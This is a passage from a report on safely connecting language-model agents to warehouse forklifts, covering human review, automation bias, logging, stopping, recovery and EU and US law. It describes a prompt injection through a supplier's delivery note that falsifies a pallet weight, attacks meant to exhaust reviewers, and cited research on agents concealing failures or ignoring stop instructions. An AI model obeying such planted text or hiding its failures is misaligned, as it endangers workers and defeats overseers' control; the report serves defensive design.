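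Limiting what the model decides can also improve the result. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) compared two ways of using language models to decide how much stock to order. In one, GPT-4o talked to the manager and chose the quantities. In the other, the models only asked questions and explained the answer, while conventional optimisation software calculated the quantities. The second system's inventory costs were 32.1% lower. Giving GPT-4o all the correct figures did not significantly improve its results, which suggests that its weakness was the calculation.

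The managers in that experiment were simulated, and GPT-4o is an old model. Newer models may calculate better or call an optimisation program themselves, so the gap may have shrunk. The study still shows that a model can be useful without making the final decision. In a warehouse, much of its value may come from reading 300 suppliers' documents and explaining what is wrong with a delivery, and it can do both without permission to start a forklift.

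The two sides are partly talking about different limits. A load sensor or a ban on closed zones rejects orders that nobody should want, so it reduces usefulness very little if the rules are accurate. A plan fixed in advance also blocks steps that would have been right. It makes sense to start with the limits on movement and add fixed plans for jobs in which outside text can lead to a movement that those limits would allow. How much usefulness the fixed plans remove depends on how often such a job needs a step that nobody foresaw. A company can count those cases in its own records before it gives an agent any control over the machines.

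## How should people approve, watch, stop and recover such a system?

Companies often want a person to approve an agent's orders before a machine moves, in addition to the automatic checks. The staff of the fictional warehouse would not have enough time for this. At 20 seconds per order, reviewing 6,000 movements would take about 33 hours a day. The fleet starts a movement every 12 seconds, so a single reviewer would fall further behind with every order, and two would hardly have time to rest.

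The company can use software to flag suspicious orders. If it flags 2% of all orders, the reviewer gets 120 a day, which take 40 minutes to check. If an attacker has placed three hostile orders among the day's movements, only one alert in 40 is real, even if the software flags all three.

Suppose also that screening and review together catch each hostile order with 90% probability, independently of the others. The chance of catching all three is 0.9³, or about 73%, so at least one gets through on about 27% of such days. In practice, the catches would hardly be independent, because orders from one attacker tend to look alike. If screening and review always caught either all three or none, all three would get through on 10% of such days and none on the other 90%.

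A 90% catch rate is also demanding. If the software flags 95% of hostile orders, the reviewer has to recognise almost 95% of those.

### How well reviewers perform

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, one approval prompt contained a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

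Anthropic used this result to justify making the classifier the default in its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a shift leader who knows the racks would probably do better. But a reviewer who catches 13.6% of hostile orders would catch all three in a day only about one day in 400.

The test also shows that a second check can add little. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of them. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16.

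The task is harder when real attacks are rare. Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people who rarely find a target demand more evidence before they report one. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern. On the day of an attack, one of the warehouse reviewer's 40 alerts is real. With one such day a year, only one alert in 14,600 would be real.

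False alarms also lead people to dismiss warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that hospital staff overrode a median of 87% of warnings about drug interactions. Many of those overrides may have been right. At one medical centre, a later review classed 92% of the alerts as clinically insignificant. The centre redesigned the system and cut alerts by 75%, and staff accepted the system more readily.

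A reviewer who sees the agent's proposal first may adopt its errors. This is called **automation bias**. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course scored 14 percentage points lower when half of the cases came with flawed advice.

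*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies with strong effects had used online workers with no stake in the outcome. But the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, and they still followed wrong suggestions. It would be reckless to run a warehouse on the assumption that a reviewer will catch 90% of errors.

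### More approvals can make a system less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires. The reviewer judges a fixed number of actions perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further action, down to a floor of 20%. With that number set to 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through when software sent every action for review, and 42% got through when it sent 64% of actions.

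Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the simulation used only 125 actions, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Under the same assumptions, someone who reviewed the warehouse's 120 flagged orders in one sitting would recognise about half of the hostile ones. If five people reviewed 24 orders each, they would stay within their capacity.

An attacker can exploit this fatigue by sending many harmless requests before the harmful one. In Turan's simulation, 50 such requests raised the attack success rate from zero to 40% when the software forwarded most routine actions to the reviewer. When it forwarded about a quarter of them, the attacker needed roughly 100 requests before the rate began to rise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind also expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

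### Which orders need approval

The company should require human approval only for orders whose consequences are serious or hard to undo. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from five countries wrote together, advises that system designers or operators decide which actions need approval. If the agent made this decision itself, a misled agent could classify its own order as harmless.

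| Order | Why a person should approve it | What the reviewer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Trip to a destination that is new for this item | It may divert goods or block an exit | The matching customer order or return, and a current map of the bay |
| First movement after a change to master data | One false value affects every later pallet | Old and new values, the source document, earlier deliveries and a scale reading |
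| Storage of hazardous goods | The truck's sensors cannot tell what a container holds | A photo of the label, the safety data sheet and the contents of neighbouring bays |
| Any order that requires somebody to raise or disable a limit | The change also removes protection from later orders | The reason, the load sign on the rack and a second person's approval |

If these rules reduce the 120 daily reviews to 12, the reviewer can spend 3 minutes and 20 seconds on each in the same 40 minutes. This helps only if the hostile orders are still among the 12, so the company has to test the rules against attacks as well as count the reviews they remove.

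What the approval screen shows matters as much as which actions need approval. Suppose a supplier's email has changed a pallet's recorded weight from 1,200 kg to 700 kg. The screen could read "Store pallet, 700 kg, bay limit 1,000 kg", and a careful person would approve it. The same person would probably refuse if the screen instead showed that the email had changed the weight and that the last eight pallets had weighed about 1,200 kg on the scale. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found this problem in 31 of 290 reports about agents that work with files. In those reports, the approval prompt showed a command without its effects.

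A fluent explanation from the model is a poor substitute for such evidence, because a misled model can accurately explain how it reached a wrong decision. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. Ratings from other models can help. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher when they saw how well to expect the model to perform in general, along with three other models' ratings of the accuracy of its advice on the case. But if all the models read the same false weight, their agreement would not show that the weight is correct.

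Asking approvers to decide before they see the agent's proposal also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). For example, the screen could ask where a 1,200 kg pallet should go before showing the agent's choice. This takes time, so it is more practical for 12 orders a day than for 120.

Rejecting an order should take no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when a correction required extra work. If nobody answers, the order should wait. If the system instead approved unanswered orders after ten minutes, an attacker could get one approved by sending it during a shift change.

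The company can also ask people to approve a whole job, such as "change this weight and store the 12 pallets of delivery 881", before the agent starts. Anthropic reports that users of its coding tool reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably reject a plan because they want different work, not because they have noticed a danger. A plan still shows the reviewer the changed weight together with the movements that depend on it.

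### Tracing a movement to its source

A reviewer sees a few orders, so the company needs a log of all of them. The log has to connect the text that the agent read with the movement that followed. One job number can link the entries, as in this record of the altered weight:

| Stage | What the log keeps |
|---|---|
| Source | An unchanged copy of the delivery note, its sender and its time of arrival |
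| Model | The model version, its full input and the tool call it wrote |
| ERP change | The old weight of 1,200 kg, the new weight of 700 kg and the agent's identity |
| Approval | The reviewer's name, what the screen showed and the decision |
| Movement | The transport task, the fleet manager's order number, the truck, the bay and any measured weight |

The command gateway should store the job number with the fleet manager's order number. Without this link, investigators would have to match thousands of ERP changes to truck movements by timestamp.

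CISA recommends that the agent's separate identity also appear in the log, so staff can list everything the agent changed. The agent must not have permission to edit the log. The Australian Signals Directorate advises running agents in an environment that cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete log entries until a person reviews it.

The log should record what the software did, separately from the model's account of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures or gave reasons that did not match what drove their actions. Full logs grow quickly because an agent may reread the same long document many times. Storing each version once and referring to it by number keeps the log manageable.

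### Patterns across ordinary orders

Some attacks become visible only across many orders. If suppliers' honest weight corrections go up as often as down, one downward correction is unremarkable, but ten in a row from the same supplier would occur by chance in only one of 1,024 series of ten. Such a run should trigger an alert, but the supplier may have switched to lighter packaging, so somebody should weigh a pallet before anyone stops the fleet.

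Other combinations also deserve an alert:

- The WMS rejects a task, the agent changes a record, and the same task then passes.
- Many tasks send pallets to bays beside one emergency exit.
- Agents at different sites start making the same unusual change after a model update.

These alerts cause false alarms too, and CISA advises comparing their number with how often real problems occur. If a pattern alert went off by mistake in 1% of the warehouse's 7,300 operating hours a year, staff would have 73 false alarms, about three every two weeks. They could investigate each one properly, which they could not do with 120 alerts a day.

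### Three ways to stop

If an alert turns out to be real, "switch it off" can mean several things.

| Action | What ends | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the agent's rights | New tool calls from the agent | Tasks already in the WMS, false records and all machines |
| Halt new tasks | New trips, whoever requested them | Trips that trucks have already begun |
| Stop the machines | Movement | Any hazard from where the trucks and loads now are |

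To stop the agent, the company has to revoke its rights in the ERP system and the warehouse management system, because a misled model may ignore an instruction to stop. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that some programs check permissions once and then reuse the result, so an agent could continue working after an administrator has removed its rights. Staff can test for this in a drill by revoking the rights and then trying a tool call from the agent's account.

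Tasks already in the queue need separate treatment. If the agent has left 60 tasks there and the forklifts handle them next, they will finish in 12 minutes at 300 movements an hour. Staff can hold only these tasks if the WMS records who created each one. If staff halt all new tasks instead, the forklifts will still finish the part of their route that the fleet manager has released.

Stopping every machine at once is right if somebody is in danger, and anyone nearby should be able to press the emergency stop. In other cases, stopping everything can create new hazards. One forklift may stop with a pallet 6 metres up, another may block an emergency exit, and a robot arm may stop while holding a box above a conveyor.

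The company therefore has to plan a **safe state** for each machine and each kind of incident. For a routine stop, a forklift can set its load on the floor and park in a marked area away from exits. If the rack limits may be false, it must not place the pallet in its assigned bay. If somebody may be under the forks, it must not lower them until a person has checked. The worker who died in 2015 was under raised forks when the truck resumed its job by itself.

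Software can react faster than people, but it should start with the least disruptive action. Automatically revoking the agent's rights after a clear alarm causes little disruption, since the WMS can continue on fixed rules. If the same alarm stopped all 20 forklifts, an attacker could halt the warehouse by triggering it. Machines should also stay stopped until a person has checked the queue and restarted them, because they may otherwise resume the hostile tasks.

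### Working without the agent

CISA recommends a fallback to conventional automation or manual work for every process that uses AI. In the warehouse, the first choice is to let the WMS create tasks by fixed rules, without the agent. But the WMS still lists 700 kg for the pump housings, so its tasks will continue to overload racks unless staff first correct or block that record.

If nobody trusts the WMS either, people have to move the goods. Suppose the warehouse has four conventional forklifts that work at the same pace as the automated ones. Their drivers can make 60 movements an hour, a fifth of the normal number. Managers need to decide beforehand which customers come first and print the lists drivers would need. Manual work may last longer than a few days. Asahi's staff handled orders by hand for about two months.

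Such work also requires practice. Mitchell and colleagues summarise an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: operators lose skill and awareness as a system takes over more of their work, so they are least prepared when it fails. A monthly shift without the agent would maintain operators' skills and show whether the printed lists still match the building.

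### Repairing records, memory and stock

Staff first have to find what the agent changed. Restoring last week's backup would bring back the correct weight but also erase the new locations from up to 42,000 movements. Reversing the suspicious changes one by one is usually better, starting with everything that followed from the hostile document. Staff also need to check the previous values, because the attack may have begun earlier than anyone thinks.

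Next, staff clean the agent's memory. The robot design by Nagaraja and colleagues keeps three stores between tasks: session memory, a library of tools, and the prompts with their safety rules. An ERP agent also has its notes on finished jobs and the free-text fields in the records. The order of cleaning matters because if staff clear the agent's notes while the delivery note is still where the agent can find it, the agent may read it again and write the same false rule.

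To recover from an attack, staff can first copy everything as evidence, then move the hostile document out of the agent's reach, correct the records, and restore the agent's memory, tools and prompts to versions from before the attack. They should issue new credentials if an intruder may have seen the old ones. They can then rerun the original job in a test system, with the hostile document included, to check whether the document still misleads the agent.

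Even when the records are correct, misplaced pallets still have to be moved back. If a warehouse has 10,000 storage bays and each takes two minutes to check, a full count would take 333 hours of work. If staff can use the log to narrow the search to 200 bays, one person can check them in less than seven hours. Overloaded racks have priority, and people should stay out of the aisles beside them until a specialist has decided how to unload the racks.

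The log could be incomplete, so staff should also check a random sample of 300 other bays, which takes another ten hours. If all 300 match the records, the error rate among the rest is probably below 1%. If several don't match, the company needs the full count.

### Rehearsing before live use

A company can practise all of this in a simulator before the agent controls a real truck. CISA recommends starting with simple tests that are quick to repeat, then moving to more realistic systems outside production, including some real hardware. For the warehouse, the simulator could replay a normal day of 6,000 movements using copies of the ERP system, the WMS and the fleet manager. The simulator must not be connected to the live fleet manager.

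The testers then add attacks without telling the reviewers when to expect them. These include the false weight and a hidden instruction in a delivery note. They measure how many hostile orders the reviewers catch, how long staff take to revoke the agent's rights, how many of its tasks still run afterwards and where each truck ends up. They also have staff repair the records and compare the result with a correct copy.

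A few successful drills prove little. Reviewers would have to catch 29 hostile orders in a row to show with 95% confidence that they catch more than 90% of them. At three drills a day, that takes ten days.

The result could still be too optimistic, because test cases make people more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a rare letter T among shapes like an L. Adding 50 test images with a known target and feedback improved detection of the real targets. Airports similarly project images of weapons into luggage scans. A further experiment used two kinds of target, and people improved more on the kind that the test images showed more often.

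The warehouse should keep planting test orders after the agent goes live, and vary the errors in them. Reviewers tested only on false weights may get better at spotting them but still miss wrong destinations. The gateway has to remove every planted order after the reviewer decides, so that a mistaken approval doesn't send a real truck.

Because a simulator can get physical details wrong, the next step is to test the agent with one real forklift in a closed area, initially without a load. After that, the agent can propose tasks for the live warehouse while the old rules still control the trucks, and staff can compare its proposals with what the old rules do. If the proposals are good enough, the company can let the agent create tasks for one aisle and a few harmless products. The company should decide beforehand which results would make it revoke that permission.

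## What do laws, standards and official guidance require, and of whom?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a law specifically for language models that create movement orders. A company that connects an agent to its forklifts has to work out its duties from separate rules on machines, software, AI systems and workplaces. Government agencies have published advice that fits the situation better, but it is voluntary.

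### Official guidance

On 3 December 2025, CISA published its principles for AI in operational technology (OT) together with the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and six other bodies. The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure and has four principles:

- Understand AI and its particular risks, and train staff.
- Consider whether a specific job in OT needs AI, and what that would mean for data, vendors and existing equipment.
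- Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
- Embed oversight and failsafe mechanisms.

Operators should first check whether established technology would do the job, and they may decide against using AI. NSA (2025) summarizes the advice as using AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks.

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT), because the models can generate plausible falsehoods. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT unless a person is involved, because of safety concerns and delays.

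The fictional warehouse appears to follow the first piece of advice, since its agent doesn't decide when a truck brakes. But the agent can change a pallet's recorded weight, and a wrong weight can make a rack collapse, so changing it should probably count as a safety decision. The second piece of advice is more open to dispute, because a transport task is less direct than a speed command and an operator could claim that it isn't active control.

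The later guidance on agents, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026, is stricter. The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad access to critical systems. An agent that can edit master data and send out forklifts would probably exceed those limits. The agencies also want company policies to define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. They give the example of several agents that each make part of a decision. If the decision is wrong, nobody can establish which part caused the error.

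CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four US government departments and agencies, came out on 29 April. Zero trust means that no user or device gets access merely because it is already inside the network, and that defenders assume an intruder has got in. CISA warns against copying office IT measures into OT, where a blocked login can stop a physical process. It advises operators to:

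- keep the login systems of IT and OT separate, with no direct trust between them;
- let OT send data out and keep inbound connections to a minimum;
- separate control systems from safety systems;
- keep a documented way in for emergencies.

Every change in OT should also go through a formal review that includes engineering, safety, operations and maintenance. For an agent, this could matter more than the advice on logins. If the company treats an agent connected to the WMS as a new source of movement orders, a safety engineer has to review it before it goes live. The company could miss this step because connecting the agent involves no work on the trucks and may look like an office software project.

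All of this is voluntary, and the December 2025 guidance states that it imposes no requirements. After an accident, though, a lawyer could use the guidance to show what a careful company should have known. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) tells organisations to anticipate rising compliance expectations and to document how they reduced the risks.

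### European product rules and their dates

EU law puts most of the duties on whoever places a product on the market. The relevant rules start at different times.

| Date | What starts to apply | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act | Companies that provide or use AI systems |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties of the Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected hardware and software |
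| 9 December 2026 | National laws under the new Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after that date | Makers and importers, including software makers |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Makers of machines and safety components |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses, such as some systems that manage workers | Companies that provide or use such systems |
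| 11 December 2027 | Remaining duties of the Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected hardware and software |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products, and matching requirements for machinery | Makers of the products |

The AI Act's dates for high-risk systems have changed. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July, days before the original deadline. The Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). Some older summaries say the Machinery Regulation applies from 14 January 2027, but an official correction moved that date to 20 January. IBF Solutions lists the other dates that the correction changed.

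### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces a directive from 2006 that had no explicit requirements on cyberattacks. It applies to machines that manufacturers place on the market from January 2027, so a warehouse's existing forklifts stay under the old rules unless somebody modifies them substantially.

Two of its requirements concern attackers. The first is **protection against corruption**, where corruption means altered software or data. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental and deliberate changes, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in that software.

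Under the second requirement, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard. The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither operators nor a learning machine may change settings in a way that could lead to danger.

In the example of the altered pallet weight, the manufacturer's duty depends on how the forklift is built. If the truck uses the weight from the order to decide how high it may lift, that weight is safety-critical data and the manufacturer has to protect it. If the truck weighs the load itself, the ERP record has no role in its safety functions, so the manufacturer has no reason under this requirement to check where the record came from. In both cases the duty concerns the truck, and the regulation doesn't protect a rack from a pallet that is too heavy, because a rack is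 not a machine.

### When is an agent a safety component?

The AI Act's strictest product rules apply only to high-risk AI. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is either a safety component of the machine or itself such a product, and if an independent body must assess the product.

The July amendments changed the first condition so that a safety component is one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Union then added two paragraphs. The first excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance optimisation. Under the second, systems whose failure would endanger health and safety still count, even if the first would exclude them.

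An ERP vendor would rely on the first paragraph because it sells the agent as automation. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, support the vendor. According to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A worker injured by a falling pallet would rely on the second paragraph and argue that the agent's failure caused the danger, regardless of how the vendor marketed the agent.

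Even if the worker won that argument, the agent might not be high-risk. It runs in the ERP system, so it is doubtful whether it is a component of the forklift. The second condition is also hard to meet, because manufacturers can assess most driverless trucks themselves. An independent body must be involved mainly when a safety function uses machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". Whether that includes a language model that no longer changes after training is debatable.

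An AI guard that checks a robot's plans for danger, such as RoboGuard, could therefore face the strict rules because it has a safety function by design, while the agent that creates the dangerous order probably would not. Even a command gateway without AI could count as a safety component under the Machinery Regulation if a company sells it as software that performs a safety function. Regulating safeguards strictly makes sense because people rely on them, but it gives vendors a reason to describe them as convenience features.

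The amendments move the requirements for high-risk AI from the AI Act into machinery law. The European Commission's additions to the Machinery Regulation must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, logs, human oversight, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French body for occupational risk prevention and insurance, expects in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that a manufacturer will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. How demanding the new requirements will be depends on texts the Commission still has to adopt.

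Even if its agent is not high-risk, the warehouse must take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who work with the agent, although it need not guarantee any particular level. If the agent also assigned work to human drivers based on their individual behaviour, it could fall under the high-risk rules for managing workers, which start to apply in December 2027.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

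The Cyber Resilience Act already requires makers of connected products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on a severe incident within a month of the 72-hour notification. The reports go to the national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the maker must also inform affected users. These duties also cover products that were already on the market.

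The act's reporting duties fit a flaw like the one in SAP's Visual Composer well, because it was a specific defect with a patch. They fit a misled agent less well. The act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and a model that follows an instruction in a delivery note seems to have one. But if every successful prompt injection counted, vendors might have to report a weakness they can't fully remove. A false weight is even harder to classify, because the software processed the wrong number as its maker intended.

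The act also leaves out some cloud services. It covers a remote service only if the product needs the service for one of its functions and the product's maker developed the service or was responsible for its development. A gateway that an ERP vendor runs in the cloud for many makes of robot would usually not be part of the robot maker's product. Other EU law, mainly the NIS2 directive on network security, covers many cloud providers but regulates the company rather than the product.

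### Rules in the United States

No US federal statute sets out equivalent duties for AI in machinery. Employers' duties come mainly from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Its general duty clause requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The regulator, OSHA, can use the clause where no detailed rule exists, but it must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible remedy existed. Published attacks and official guidance make it harder for an employer to argue that nobody knew of the risk.

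OSHA has no standard specifically for robots, but several of its older rules cover the consequences of a wrong movement order:

| OSHA rule | What it requires | Possible breach in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Storage of materials | Stored goods must not create a hazard | A 1,200 kg pallet in a bay rated for 1,000 kg |
| Exit routes | Exits must stay free of obstructions | Pallets waiting beside an emergency exit |
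| Control of hazardous energy | Workers must isolate a machine's energy before servicing it | A truck that starts while a technician is under the forks |
| Powered industrial trucks | Users need the maker's written approval for changes that affect capacity and safe operation | A model that sets a truck's speed without that approval |

These rules apply whatever caused the hazard. An inspector can issue a citation for the overloaded rack without understanding prompt injection. But the rules address the resulting hazard and give the employer little help in designing the agent's limits.

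An injured employee can usually claim workers' compensation but in most cases cannot sue the employer for negligence. The employee's lawyers therefore tend to look for another company to sue, such as the robot maker, the integrator or the software vendor. State law governs those claims, and states differ on whether software counts as a product.

### What IEC 62443 adds

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems. Its main contribution is a method for deciding how much protection each part of a site needs. The series is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it. CISA aligned its zero-trust guide with the series.

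Engineers first divide the site into **zones**, groups of equipment with the same security needs. They then identify the **conduits**, the communication links between zones, and assess the risk for each. Every zone and conduit gets a target **security level**:

- Level 1 protects against accidental or casual misuse.
- Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks with simple means and general skills.
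- Level 3 protects against sophisticated attacks by people who know industrial systems.
- Level 4 protects against such attackers when they also have large resources and strong motivation.

The standard distinguishes between the target security level, the level a product can provide, and the level the finished site achieves. A fleet manager with level 3 security functions gives the warehouse little protection if the installer leaves half of them switched off.

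The fictional warehouse could put the fleet manager and command gateway in one zone, the forklifts and robot arms in a second, and the scanners and safety controllers in a third. It might choose level 2 for the first two zones and level 3 for the safety zone. The ERP system and its agent would stay outside all three, and the queue that carries their tasks to the gateway would be a conduit with its own requirements.

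The levels rank attackers by skill and resources, which works poorly for a misled agent. Writing a false weight into a delivery note takes almost no technical skill, yet the resulting task comes from an authorised account through the permitted conduit. The standard requires control systems to check the syntax and content of their inputs, but a valid task for the wrong bay passes a simple check of that kind. Engineers therefore have to add the threat to their risk assessment themselves and set a rule, such as comparing the stated weight with a load sensor reading.

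### Does a forklift's approval cover a model added later?

In Europe, a forklift's manufacturer usually declares that the truck meets the requirements and attaches the CE mark, rather than having an outside body certify it. The declaration covers the truck's intended use and any misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, but not whether somebody should have sent the truck a particular order.

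Adding an agent can change this only if it is a **substantial modification**. Under the Machinery Regulation, that is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that makes new protective measures necessary. These measures must be either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine.

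| Change | Substantial modification? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An agent creates ordinary transport tasks in the WMS | Probably not | The truck receives the same kind of order as before |
| A model chooses routes and speeds | Depends on the truck | The manufacturer may have planned for it, and existing safety functions may be enough |
| A model changes the scanner's protection zones | Probably yes | The change reaches into the safety control system |

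The first row describes the normal case for ERP agents, and its answer is unsatisfactory because the agent can increase the risk to everyone near the racks without changing the truck in any way the definition covers.

The regulation treats several machines as one if they are arranged and controlled to function as a whole. A robot arm with its conveyor and fence clearly fits. A lawyer could argue that twenty forklifts under one fleet manager do too, but that case is borderline because each truck can also work alone. If they did count as one machine, whoever assembled the fleet would have to assess the risks of the whole, probably including the link to the warehouse management system (WMS). No court appears to have decided whether a fleet that takes orders from a language model counts as one machine.

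EUROGIP stresses the assessment that manufacturers no longer have to make, while the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) stresses the work that remains. It advises manufacturers to carry out risk assessments based on current technical standards even before harmonised standards exist, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. On that view, a robot maker that promotes its truck for use with AI agents would be unwise to ignore published attacks on those agents.

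### Who is responsible for the altered weight?

If the rack with the 1,200 kg pallets collapses and injures a worker in the EU, five companies could be involved, besides the supplier whose mailbox the attacker took over.

| Company | Main duties | Its likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| ERP vendor | Secure software, and reports of exploited flaws where the Cyber Resilience Act applies | The agent used the customer's records and permissions |
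| Model provider | Technical information for companies that build on its general-purpose model | It had no control over the tools that the vendor gave the model |
| Robot maker | A safe truck that resists tampering | The truck carried out a valid order safely |
| Integrator | Sound installation, and a manufacturer's duties if it builds a combined machine or modifies one substantially | It built what the contract specified |
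| Employer | A safe workplace, suitable equipment and trained staff | It relied on specialists |

The employer has the weakest defence because EU workplace law makes it responsible for safety in every aspect of the work, even if it hires outside experts. It must also assess the risks of the equipment it chooses. The other parties may each have a reasonable defence, so an injured worker could struggle to identify which company is at fault.

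SAP's description of Embodied AI makes partners responsible for physical movements and SAP for the business response. This split is sensible for engineers, but it leaves a gap in the case of the altered weight. The partner did its part, since the movement was flawless, and the business response was correct for a 700 kg pallet. The description makes nobody responsible for checking that the pallet really weighed 700 kg, a job that would probably fall to the customer in practice. Because the description covers an architecture, a customer's contract may divide liability differently.

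A contract can close this gap if it names the company that has to confirm safety-relevant records before a machine acts on them. CISA advises operators to negotiate other terms that would have OT vendors explain which AI features a product contains and where the models run, disclose signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and let the operator switch AI features off. The warehouse would also want notice before the vendor changes the model, since the warehouse's tests apply only to the old one.

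The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, but this duty is not among the rules that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. A robot maker that builds another company's language model into a high-risk safety function may therefore have to negotiate for information that a provider in another sector could demand by law. Makers of general-purpose models must still give documentation to the companies that integrate those models, but not to the warehouse that uses the robot.

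The new Product Liability Directive should make the injured worker's claim easier. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a maker remains fully liable for a defect even if an attacker also contributed to the harm. The worker still has to show that a product was defective. The warehouse cannot use the directive to claim for damage to its own racks and pallets, because it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

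In such a case, courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses. A vendor that keeps the agent's inputs and tool calls could use them to show that the false weight came from the supplier's mailbox. The records might also show that the agent accepted a 42% drop in weight without requesting confirmation.
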